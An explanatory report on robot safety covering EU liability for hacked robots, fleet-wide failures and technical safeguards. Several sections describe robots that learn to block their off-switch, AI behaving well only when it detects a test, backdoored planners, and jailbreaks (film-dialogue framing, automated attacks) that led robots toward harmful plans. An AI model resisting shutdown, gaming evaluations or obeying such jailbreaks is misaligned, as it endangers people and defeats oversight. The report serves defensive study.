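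The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Robots on the market before then stay under rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new rules treat software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a robot is liable for its defects. A robot manufacturer would likewise be liable for a backdoor in an AI model it bought from a supplier, if the backdoor made the robot defective.

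A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, so a robot can be defective because it is too easy to hack. It can also be defective if it becomes dangerous when its internet connection drops.

Most importantly for victims of hijackings, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because someone else also contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The victim can claim the full amount from the manufacturer and leave the manufacturer to pursue the hacker. The manufacturer is still liable only if the product was defective, and not every hacked robot is, since no robot can be perfectly secure.

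Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control or from their failure to supply a necessary security update. They keep it if they supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. They can also argue that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have revealed the defect, but their own ignorance of it is not enough, and member states may restrict this defence. As AI gets better at finding software flaws, manufacturers will probably find it harder to argue that nobody could have discovered one.

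If a robot injures its owner after he negligently ignored its updates, a court may reduce or refuse his compensation. A patient injured by a hospital's robot has no say in its updates, so she is not at fault if the hospital neglects them. The manufacturer might still argue that the hospital is responsible for the missing update. That argument looks weak if the robot was sold with the flaw, because it was then arguably defective from the start. Courts have yet to decide such a case.

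The directive would do little for most of the hacking victims described so far. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not breaches of privacy or ordinary distress. The families whose vacuums strangers could access would have to rely on data protection law or national rules.

The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive them. Stanciuc reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, while the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari said the EU's existing AI Act was enough. For physical injuries, the new directive already treats software much like other products. The case for further rules is stronger for harms the directive doesn't cover, such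 as discrimination and purely financial losses.

American law is less uniform, because product liability there comes mostly from the states, whose courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A manufacturer can often argue that a criminal's act was so unforeseeable that it breaks the link between the defect and the injury. That argument would be difficult for a company that had ignored a warning about the flaw the attacker used. Such a company might also face punitive damages, which the EU directive does not provide. Some states also let juries assign part of the fault to the criminal, which may leave the victim with less money if the criminal is never found.

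### One injury, two causes

Suppose an EU hospital buys a delivery robot in 2027. The robot hits a patient by the lifts and breaks her hip, although a nurse pressed "pause" in time. The button only sends a message to the robot's main software.

In one version of the case, an intruder has altered the hospital robot's software to ignore the pause button and drive at people. The intruder used a flaw that a researcher had reported five months earlier to the manufacturer, which did nothing, so the hospital had no update to install. In the other version, a faulty part makes the laser scanner fail. This freezes the program that handles both the scanner and the pause button, and the motors continue at the last speed they were set to. The hospital had maintained the robot on schedule.

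| Party | Blame after the hack | Liability after the hack | Blame after the sensor fault | Liability after the sensor fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Severe, for deliberately endangering her | Liable, if anyone can find them | No attacker | No attacker |
| Robot's manufacturer | Serious, for ignoring the report and for the stop button | Liable for a defective robot | Considerable, for a stop button that one frozen program could disable | Liable for a defective robot |
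| Scanner's manufacturer | None | None | Little, if it tested the part properly | Liable as well, if the scanner was defective |
| Hospital | Little, unless it knew of the danger | Only if national law finds it negligent or otherwise liable | Little, for the same reason | Only if national law finds it negligent or otherwise liable |
| Nurse | None | Very unlikely | None | Very unlikely |

The patient's claim against the robot's manufacturer is much the same whether the robot was hacked or malfunctioned, and one reason for blaming the manufacturer applies in both cases. A stop button that cut power to the motors directly would probably have saved her from both the intruder and the frozen program. Neither the attacker's guilt nor the rarity of the scanner fault excuses the manufacturer for leaving it out. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as many robot makers are, she can also claim from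 the company that imported the robot.

Small changes to the facts would shift the blame. If the manufacturer had issued an update and the hospital had ignored it for months, the hospital would deserve much of the blame the table assigns to the manufacturer. If a visitor had held a door open because the robot asked her to, she would deserve almost no blame, and her help would not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If the nurse had noticed the robot ignoring commands the day before and told nobody, she would deserve some blame, but less than a manager who had discouraged staff from reporting faults.

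The patient may never learn whether the robot's program was altered or froze, since both would look the same to her. She may still get compensation. She normally has to prove the defect and its link to her injury, but a court can presume a defect if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, or if the robot lacks activity logs that the law requires. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. Blame is harder to settle without those logs, because an investigator may be unable to tell whether the manufacturer's neglect of the security report contributed to her broken hip.

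## Effects on society when many robots can fail or be hijacked together

If the manufacturer of the robot that broke that patient's hip sold the same model to a hundred hospitals, every one of those robots has the same weak stop button and the same unfixed flaw, and will probably get the same next update. Worn motors usually fail one at a time, but a single event can trigger a software flaw in every copy at once. Engineers call this kind of simultaneous failure a *common-cause failure*.

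### The same average, a different risk

Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping on any given day. If the robots fail separately, one stops on an average day. Now suppose they never fail separately, but a fault in their shared software has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping them all on any given day. The long-run average is still one stopped robot a day.

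| | Isolated faults | One common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of robots stopped per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days when no robot stops | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days when ten or more stop | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Time for 20 technicians to restart them, at half an hour each | Half an hour on nearly any day | 25 hours |

The company would wait about 25,000 years for isolated faults to stop ten robots in one day, but less than three years, on average, for the common fault to stop 1,000. Real fleets have both kinds of fault, and an average failure rate does not distinguish them.

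Shared faults also weaken backups. If two dispatch servers each fail on one day in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. But if the company installs the same faulty update on both, the second server is little help.

An attacker can make a mass failure worse by choosing the day it happens, as someone with Azdoufal's access to Energize Lab's robots could have done. But shared software also makes repairs faster, since a manufacturer can fix every unit remotely, as the maker of Shark robots did. If every robot ran different software, each flaw would affect fewer robots, but engineers would have far more programs to check.

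### Stopped cars in Wuhan and San Francisco

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, began stopping in the middle of roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the Wuhan fleet had over 1,000 taxis in late 2024, so the failure may have stopped only about a tenth of it.

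Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose taxi stopped on an elevated ring road. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the taxis.

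The police blamed a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days later, gives the same explanation and adds that the lost connection triggered a rule that made the cars stop where they were. Baidu had not published its own explanation by September, so this account is the most likely one but remains unconfirmed. None of these reports mentions an attacker.

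If the account is right, each car did what its designers intended. They had chosen stopping as its *safe state*, the condition a machine should enter when something goes wrong. Stopping is reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but much less so for a hundred cars on busy main roads, where they also delay anyone coming to help. Zhu thought the cars should have pulled over.

San Francisco had a different kind of shared failure in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights in a third of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street or pulled over, and some blocked junctions. The company suspended its service until the following evening, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025).

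Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, but so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some stood still while they waited. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the streets could require freeing particular cars first.

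The cars shared a confirmation service as well as software, and the power cut made them all need the service at once. Testing one car at one traffic light without power would probably not have revealed this problem, because the service could easily handle a single request.

### What an attacker could do with a fleet

Neither stoppage seems to have been deliberate. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what people could do on purpose if they took control of robots. Their paper for the American research organisation RAND, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, sorts the possibilities by attacker and by four levels of harm.

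| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Stalking people and their families, extortion | Occasional assaults | One attack with mass casualties | None listed |
| Organised group | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several attacks with mass casualties |
| Hostile state | Stalking or threatening leaders and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency using people, AI and robots | General warfare using people, AI and robots |

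Their most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the highways and driverless locomotives block the railway. The attack endangers a million people who live or work nearby and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity.

The analysis assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper describes as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts don't agree on when it will arrive. The assumption matters because a sufficiently capable AI could steer every robot in a captured fleet, which a human attacker can't do personally, and could look for flaws in many kinds of robot at once.

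The table classifies possible events but does not give their probabilities. The lower levels are the easiest to imagine because strangers have already frightened families through their robot vacuums. Robotaxis in Wuhan have already blocked roads by accident, so that would not require AGI either. The port attack is much more speculative because it requires large numbers of capable robots, access to several different systems, and explosives.

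Vermeer and colleagues also concede that the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if people applied them properly. They would still restrict robots according to their abilities and surroundings, because a robot vacuum can be worth having even if a hundred thousand strong humanoids with a common flaw are not.

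### Four meetings about an unknown attacker

A government facing such an attack might not know who was behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four simulated crisis meetings that RAND began holding in spring 2025. Across these two-hour meetings, 50 people played the president's senior security advisers. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts.

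The meetings began with a scenario in which a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had done it. The participants discussed what to recommend, and then the scenario moved forward a week. They learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories.

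In the first half, the advice depended on whom the participants suspected:

- If China had done it, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If an AI had done it by itself, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before it spread.

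A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its urgent help, so a wrong guess about who was responsible could do more damage than the robots had. Participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. But they found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots.

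Switching the robots off was difficult because participants didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a large-scale shutdown was possible. The government would need help from manufacturers, many of them abroad, and a compromised robot might not respond to a shutdown command sent through its software. Some participants suggested asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but others replied that this could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

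The exercise is weak evidence of what a real government would do. Its designers withheld the attacker's identity, so participants predictably wanted to know it. The more useful result is that the participants' preferred responses were incompatible. They also wanted a way to distinguish an attack from an accident, which could be hard. In Wuhan, the public still has no official explanation five months after a hundred taxis stopped, so advisers in a crisis may have to act on a guess.

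### Slower effects

Perlo and colleagues divide the risks from AI-controlled robots into physical, informational, economic and social ones. RAND's scenarios mainly involve physical risks. The informational, economic and social risks include harms that could build up over years without physical contact between robots and people.

Surveillance inside homes is the informational risk with the best evidence. The DJI and Energize Lab cases showed that a single weakness can expose thousands of households. Perlo and colleagues add that a robot can move around and carries many sensors, so it can record things that a fixed camera or microphone would miss, including visitors who never agreed to be recorded. They also warn that officials or companies could use this access to watch people around the clock and use what they learn to suppress dissent, though such use is speculative.

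The other informational risk is that robots will give people false information, though this is mostly inferred. Researchers have measured how language models invent medical facts and academic citations, and people in experiments have followed robots that were wrong. It is reasonable to infer that household robots will mislead some of their owners. Perlo and colleagues go further and speculate that a robot could gradually feed a family its developer's propaganda.

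Shared software can make false information from robots both harder and easier to detect. If a woman doubts what her robot tells her and asks her neighbour's robot, it may repeat the same mistake. But a journalist who tests one robot learns something about all of them, unless somebody has tailored the false information to each household.

Dependence on robots is an economic risk in this scheme. Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that robots can reduce human employment, and the loss of skills is an inference from that finding. In RAND's port scenario, Vermeer and colleagues suggest that too few trained people might be available to repair the damage if robots had taken over much of that work.

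The loss of human skills does much more harm when many robots fail at once. If one of a hospital's 40 delivery robots breaks down, a single porter can cover for it, but if all 40 stop, the hospital suddenly needs dozens of people who know the routes and the rules for handling controlled drugs. Keeping that many people in reserve for something that might happen once in several years would be expensive, and a manager looking at the average failure rate would see no reason to do it.

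Perlo and colleagues also classify concentrated power as an economic risk. Waymo already has some of this power, since it could withdraw service from a whole city by its own decision. Perlo and colleagues infer that companies with robots will depend less on workers and so have less reason to respond to workers' needs, while customers will depend more on the companies. They raise the possibility that robots could help in a coup, though there is no direct evidence of this.

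Many leading makers of humanoid robots are Chinese, and Vermeer and colleagues fear that depending on them could expose the United States to spying and sabotage. They infer this risk from what a supplier could do, and do not show a supplier doing it. Even if a supplier were honest, anyone who hijacked its update system would gain the same control over its robots.

### Public trust after failures

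Perlo and colleagues include loss of trust among their social risks and warn that it could destabilise a society with robots everywhere. RAND expects a major attack to destroy trust. Both are predictions about events that have not happened. The driverless-taxi failures are smaller but offer some indirect evidence of how the public and officials react.

After the Wuhan outage, China stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles, so companies could not add robotaxis or expand to new cities, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report citing unnamed sources. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that permits later resumed in some cities. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August. Some residents completed rides, while others waited a long time without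 getting a car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

In the United States, Waymo kept growing after the San Francisco power cut. By August 2026 it was putting cars in 15 cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). But officials became less patient. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor asked for tougher state rules after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July. In November, California ordered the company off the state's freeways after problems at construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

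None of this evidence measures what people think. Passengers who came back may have forgiven the failure, never heard of it or just needed a taxi. Opposition can also have causes other than failures. Wuhan residents protested against Apollo Go in 2024 because they feared for taxi drivers' jobs, and regulators also paused permits then. At most, the evidence shows that publicised failures have led to restrictions and delays without ending the services.

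Fear could keep useful robots out of use. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation and notes that, according to Waymo's data, its cars have far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. If that is right, keeping the cars off the road could lead to avoidable deaths. However, the data come from the company, and crash counts leave out other harms that CNN found, such as disruption to emergency services.

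The opposite worry is that people will get used to robots and stop preparing for failures. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (July 2026) described a man who dozed off on his way home from a party in Los Angeles and woke to find firefighters opening the door. The anecdote suggests familiarity, but it is poor evidence of complacency because a passenger in a driverless taxi has no driving to do. Falling asleep would matter more if the car stopped on an elevated road and the passenger had to decide whether to get out.

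Complacency should be taken seriously more because of the arithmetic than because passengers get sleepy. People learn about isolated faults from everyday experience, because these happen often, but they learn almost nothing about faults shared by a whole fleet. The imaginary fleet with the shared fault would have a 48% chance of running for two years without a stoppage. By then, its hospital might have let the porters go, based on what looked like good evidence.

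Fear does real harm, but the restrictions so far have mostly been temporary or limited to certain roads, and people can see their effects and argue about them. Complacency about a fault shared by many robots is harder to notice before something goes wrong, so it looks like the more serious problem for large fleets, although nobody can yet say how widespread such complacency is. Companies could help people judge the risk by explaining their failures, but when Apollo Go's taxis returned to Wuhan, Baidu had not told the public what had stopped them or what it had changed.

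## Technical safeguards and their limits

If the usual account of the Wuhan stoppage is right, the taxis blocked the roads because a safeguard made them stop where they were when they lost their connection. Other safeguards protect against only some failures, and some can also cause harm.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired emergency stop | Powered movement, whatever caused it | Harm that comes before anyone presses it, and harm from the stop itself |
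| Limits on force and speed | Hard impacts and crushing | Harm that takes little force, such as a spilled hot drink or false advice |
| Redundant sensors with voting | A fault in one sensor | Faults that the sensors share, and an attacker who can alter several |
| Simple monitor that can take over | Dangerous commands from a faulty or hijacked controller | False readings that also reach the monitor, and dangers it has no rule for |
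| Authenticated commands and updates | Forged commands and altered software | Stolen passwords, misleading sights and sounds, and ordinary malfunctions |
| Plan checking | Harmful plans from a mistaken or manipulated AI model | Faults below the planner, and an attacker who reaches the checker |
| Event recorder | Some repeat accidents | The accident it records |

A safeguard's effectiveness depends largely on how separate it is from the system that might fail or be hacked. An *independent safety layer* is a mechanism that still works when the robot's main software or AI model is wrong or compromised, though few safeguards are fully independent.

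### The emergency stop

A hard-wired emergency stop breaks the circuit that feeds the motors. No program has to receive the command, so the button works even if the touchscreen has frozen or an intruder controls the software. Many robot arms also have spring-loaded brakes that clamp shut when the current stops, which keeps the arm from dropping.

The weak point of an emergency stop is often the person who has to press it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how societies govern the stopping of machines, notes that people may see and understand a hazard on an escalator and still not reach for the button. After a death on a Boston escalator, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody pressed the stop within about two minutes, which is still a long time to be trapped.

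Even someone whose only job is to press a stop button can hesitate. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop in which dancers moved with robot arms while operators stood ready to stop the arms with red buttons. One operator stopped an arm as it came close to a dancer's thigh, then apologised. She later said she had worried about spoiling the dancer's fun and had not been sure she had pressed the button properly. The study suggests that operators should practise beforehand, and hospitals could easily arrange this for nurses.

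Some users don't know how to turn a robot off. *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO* (Hung, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reviews 29 publications on a robotic baby seal that care homes use to calm and cheer people with dementia. The seal's switch is between its tail fins, and older people with dementia did not know how to turn it on or off. PARO is unlikely to injure anyone, but it made some people angry, fearful or agitated, and those who can't turn it off have to wait for a carer to do it.

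### When stopping is dangerous

A wheeled delivery robot can usually stand still without power, but a walking robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so if somebody cuts the power, it may fall on the person it was threatening. If a surgical robot stops in the middle of a cut, the patient goes on bleeding, and a gripper that opens when the power fails could let go of a blood vessel. It would be safer for the robot to hold its instruments still until the surgeon can withdraw them.

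Escalator engineers have dealt with a mild form of this problem. *The Law of Stop* explains that a "glide stop" is used for ordinary halts and slows the steps gently over as much as 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), while the emergency stop acts at once and can injure riders. Robot designers can likewise cut the power immediately or bring the machine to rest first, for example by having a humanoid kneel.

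Bringing a robot to a stable position before cutting its power requires working motors, sensors and at least some software, any of which may have failed. Cutting the power immediately works after more kinds of failure but is more likely to hurt somebody. One compromise is to give the robot a second or two to reach a stable position and then cut the power regardless, using a timer that the main computer can't change. People would still have to stay out of the area where the robot could fall.

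### Is the big red button too late?

Some researchers worry that a robot could learn to keep people from stopping it. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical score. *Enter the Matrix* (Harrison, 2017) describes an operator who sometimes has to press a big red button to stop a robot from doing something dangerous. If the robot happens to block the way to the button, it earns more reward because nobody interrupts it, and from then on it may favour actions that block the button. The paper proposes switching the robot's inputs to a simulated world when somebody presses the button, so that the robot never learns that the button reduces its reward.

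*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) suggests making the robot uncertain about what its owner wants. For example, the robot might calculate an 80% chance that an action would benefit her by 10 units and a 20% chance that it would harm her by 20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she will switch it off if the action would hurt her.

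A robot designed to maximise its user's benefit has an incentive to leave its off switch alone if it is unsure what would benefit her. This incentive weakens if she often makes mistakes about when to press the switch, and it disappears if the robot treats its own estimate of her benefit as certain. It also offers no protection against a hijacker who gives the robot a different goal.

Arnold and Scheutz, in *The "Big Red Button" Is Too Late*, grant that such proposals might work as intended and object that they address the wrong moment:

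1. A button prevents harm only if somebody presses it before the harm happens.
2. To do that, somebody has to notice that the robot is about to do wrong.
3. The button proposals include no way of noticing.
4. By the time anyone does notice, a learning robot may have picked up other bad habits, which stopping it neither reveals nor corrects.
5. Therefore people should test the robot continually while it works, and treat the button as only one form of backup.

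One example is a rescue robot whose task is to report the locations of as many wounded people as possible. It learns that wounding healthy people raises its score. A shutdown button might save later victims, but probably not the first.

Arnold and Scheutz propose an "ethical core", a layer of software beneath the AI system that the AI cannot access. From time to time the core copies the AI and tests the copy on a moral problem in a simulated world, while the original keeps working. If the copy misbehaves, a small shutdown program takes over the motors, brings the robot into a stable position and turns it off. The AI must not be able to tell that it is being tested, because it could then behave well only during tests, much as Volkswagen's engineers designed cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it.

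Arnold and Scheutz concede that a robot could pass the tests and still behave badly. They would prefer robots with explicit rules that let engineers predict what they will do, and offer the core for systems too opaque to predict that way.

Defenders of the button can accept most of this argument and still want it, because it covers failures that the tests would miss. Testing a copy of the software would not find a stuck actuator. Simulated scenarios would not reveal a backdoor triggered by one unusual word unless they contained that word. The button works even if nobody has predicted or diagnosed the problem, and even Arnold and Scheutz's design needs a way to shut the robot down.

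Whether a stop button comes too late also depends on the robot. If a delivery robot is 5 metres from a patient and moving at 1 metre per second, a nurse who takes two seconds to react and press the button stops it with 3 metres to spare, less its braking distance. A factory arm that restarts beside a worker leaves no such margin. The argument that the button comes too late is strongest for fast machines and for harm that builds up unnoticed.

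### Limits on force and speed

A speed limit works without anyone having to press a stop button, and it reduces injuries whether a faulty sensor, a bad plan or an intruder causes the collision. A moving robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 100-kilogram robot has 50 joules at 1 metre per second but only 12.5 at half that speed.

Limiting a robot's force protects people from an intruder only if the intruder can't remove the limit. Researchers at IOActive showed in 2017 that attackers can disable safety features that exist only in software. A motor too small to push hard is more secure, and so is a separate controller that the robot's main computer cannot reprogram.

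Weak robots are also less useful, since a machine that helps patients out of bed has to be strong. And low force does not prevent some kinds of harm. Barez points out that pouring from a kettle takes the same movement whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A slow robot can also block a fire exit or give a patient the wrong medicine.

### Redundant sensors and the cost of shared faults

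Designers often install several sensors to measure the same thing. With three sensors, a computer can use the middle reading and ignore an extreme one. On Qantas Flight 72, the middle reading would have been close to 2 degrees, instead of the false average of about 26, if the third sensor roughly agreed with the second. With only two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't determine which reading is wrong, so it usually has to stop any function that depends on them.

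The benefit of redundancy depends heavily on whether the sensors fail separately. Suppose a delivery robot has two channels for detecting people, and each fails once in 10,000 *demands*, meaning occasions when it needs to work. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same demand is:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

Now suppose 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as mud across the front of the robot. The chance of losing both is then about:

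0.05 × 1/10,000 = 1/200,000

The remaining, independent failures add less than one in 100 million to the total risk, so they hardly matter. A small overlap makes the pair 500 times more likely to fail. The difference is easy to see in a fleet of 1,000 robots that each meet 100 people a day.

| Arrangement | Chance of failing to detect a person | How often it happens in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 10,000 | Ten times a day |
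| Two independent channels | 1 in 100 million | About once in 1,000 days |
| Two channels that share 5% of failures | About 1 in 200,000 | About every two days |
| Two channels that an attacker can alter | No fixed chance | Whenever the attacker chooses |

A third channel of the same type would barely help if mud covered all three. Using different technologies, such as a laser scanner and a pressure-sensitive bumper, is better because the bumper works in the dark and can detect a glass door that the laser misses. Running different software on each channel also helps.

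The risk calculation for two redundant channels assumes that they fail independently, but an attacker who can alter both can make them fail together. Using different sensors makes this harder only if the attacker has to break into each one separately. On the Vision 60 robot, the same intrusion gave access to both the satellite positioning and the laser scanner.

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

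A large AI model is too complicated for anyone to check every command it might give. Engineers can instead put a much simpler program, called a monitor, between the model and the motors. The monitor lets each command through only if it calculates that the robot could still stop safely afterward. Otherwise, a simple backup controller takes over and brakes.

The monitor's calculation can be very short. If a robot is moving at 1 metre per second and the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react, the robot travels 0.2 metres before it starts braking. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes another 0.5 metres. The monitor therefore brakes whenever something is within 0.7 metres of the robot's path, plus a margin for error. It does this whether the model has misread the room or an intruder has corrupted the model.

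Perlo and colleagues list general mathematical tools for keeping robots safe, including control barrier functions. A control barrier function assigns each situation a number that is positive while the robot is safe, and the controller allows only commands that keep the number from falling below zero.

Barez argues that robots need layers of protection that "don't depend on the AI being right". Manufacturers used to make a robot arm safe by mapping its movements and putting a cage around it, but that doesn't work for a robot that invents its plans as it goes. People can't rely on the model's own refusals either, which his team got around by presenting harmful requests as dialogue for a film. One robot dog picked out crowds of people as places to put an explosive. Barez wants zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake.

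This is a strong case against relying only on the model for protection, but his proposed zones have two problems. A robot can keep its arms away from people only if it detects them correctly, so the zone could also fail if a sensor is broken or spoofed. Care robots also have to touch people, and a zone around the face that stops a robot from hitting a patient would also stop it from feeding her. Barez's kettle example shows the same limit, because a simple monitor can't distinguish a mug from a hand. Simple layers are best at preventing collisions, and a more capable system has to judge what an action means.

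Monitors can also override people by mistake, as the stall protection on Flight 72 and MCAS on the 737 MAX did. Boeing later changed MCAS to act only when its sensors agree and to let pilots overpower it if it is wrong. Both changes are a good model for robots, though people have less need to overpower a monitor that can only brake a slow machine on a flat floor.

### Authenticated commands and updates

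Authentication lets a robot check who sent a message. The manufacturer signs each update with a secret key, and the robot verifies this digital signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes the update on the way, the signature no longer matches and the robot rejects it.

In 2015, hackers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while someone was driving it, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) attributes the hack to missing code signing. The car did not check software signatures, so attackers could reprogram a chip that sent instructions to the steering and brakes.

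A signature proves where a message came from, but not that the sender should have been allowed to send it. The DJI and Unitree cloud services, for example, gave strangers access to other people's robots, so a robot could verify every command and still obey a stranger. A manufacturer might also sign an AI model without knowing that it contains a backdoor. The things a robot sees and hears carry no signature, so authentication does little to protect it from an altered road sign or a persuasive visitor.

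Signing a command doesn't guarantee that it arrives. If someone jams the radio link, the robot won't receive even a properly signed "stop". Designers can instead make the robot move only while it receives signed permission to continue, so that jamming stops it. But a jammer could then easily stop a whole fleet, and an ordinary network fault could have the same effect, as it probably did in Wuhan.

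### Checking the plan

Robot constitutions can supply the rules for a guardrail that checks a plan before the robot carries it out. Researchers have tested two other guardrails in some detail.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that combines a language model with a conventional algorithm. The language model receives general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a map of the robot's surroundings. It turns these into exact restrictions in formal logic, such as never driving to the spot where a person is standing. It never sees the user's instructions, so nobody can use them to manipulate it. The algorithm then checks the robot's plan against the restrictions and replaces any plan that breaks them.

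The tests used seven harmful tasks, including blocking an emergency exit, knocking a shelf onto someone and finding the worst place to set off a bomb. Each task had ten phrasings, which gave 70 prompts. Running every prompt in three simulated environments made 210 trials for each kind of attack.

| Attack on the robot's planner | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
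| Request inside a misleading template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Prompt from an automated attack program | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| The same program with full sight of RoboGuard's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard also let through all ten harmless tasks. The team then tried 35 harmful prompts on a real wheeled robot, and the automated attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. These results are impressive, but a system that fails 8% of the time would still have roughly a 5% chance of no failures in 35 independent trials. The prompts were also variations on only seven tasks, and ten harmless tasks are too few to rule out frequent false alarms.

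Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the algorithm always produces a plan that obeys the restrictions, but not that the restrictions are the right ones. Most of the remaining failures came from wrong restrictions, for instance when the language model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. When the model didn't reason step by step, the success rate of attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

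RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. If false sensor data hide a person, it has no basis for writing a restriction to protect them. The attackers with "full" access could read RoboGuard's internal state but not change it. An attacker who could change the rules or bypass the checker would have a much easier task.

The second system, PROTEA, is the Binghamton group's defense against hidden triggers in a robot's planner. Altaweel and colleagues wanted to catch harm that no single step reveals. Patel describes a robot that puts medicine in a cardboard box and later throws the box away. Each step looks harmless when checked on its own. PROTEA therefore removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, keeps a running record of where everything is, and uses a language model to judge each step in turn.

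The group tested PROTEA by inserting 91 harmful behaviours into 750 ordinary household plans, such as pouring detergent into a glass and then emptying the glass into a coffee maker. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The group compared PROTEA with showing a model the whole plan at once.

| Model acting as judge | Harmful plans caught: whole plan | Harmful plans caught: PROTEA | Alarms that were correct: whole plan | Alarms that were correct: PROTEA |
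|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

For these three models, PROTEA caught no more harmful plans overall and raised more false alarms, such as flagging plans to throw away clean towels or to turn on one light after switching off another. It did help three weaker models, two of which had caught only about half of the harmful plans when given each plan whole. Altaweel and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the model. All six models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

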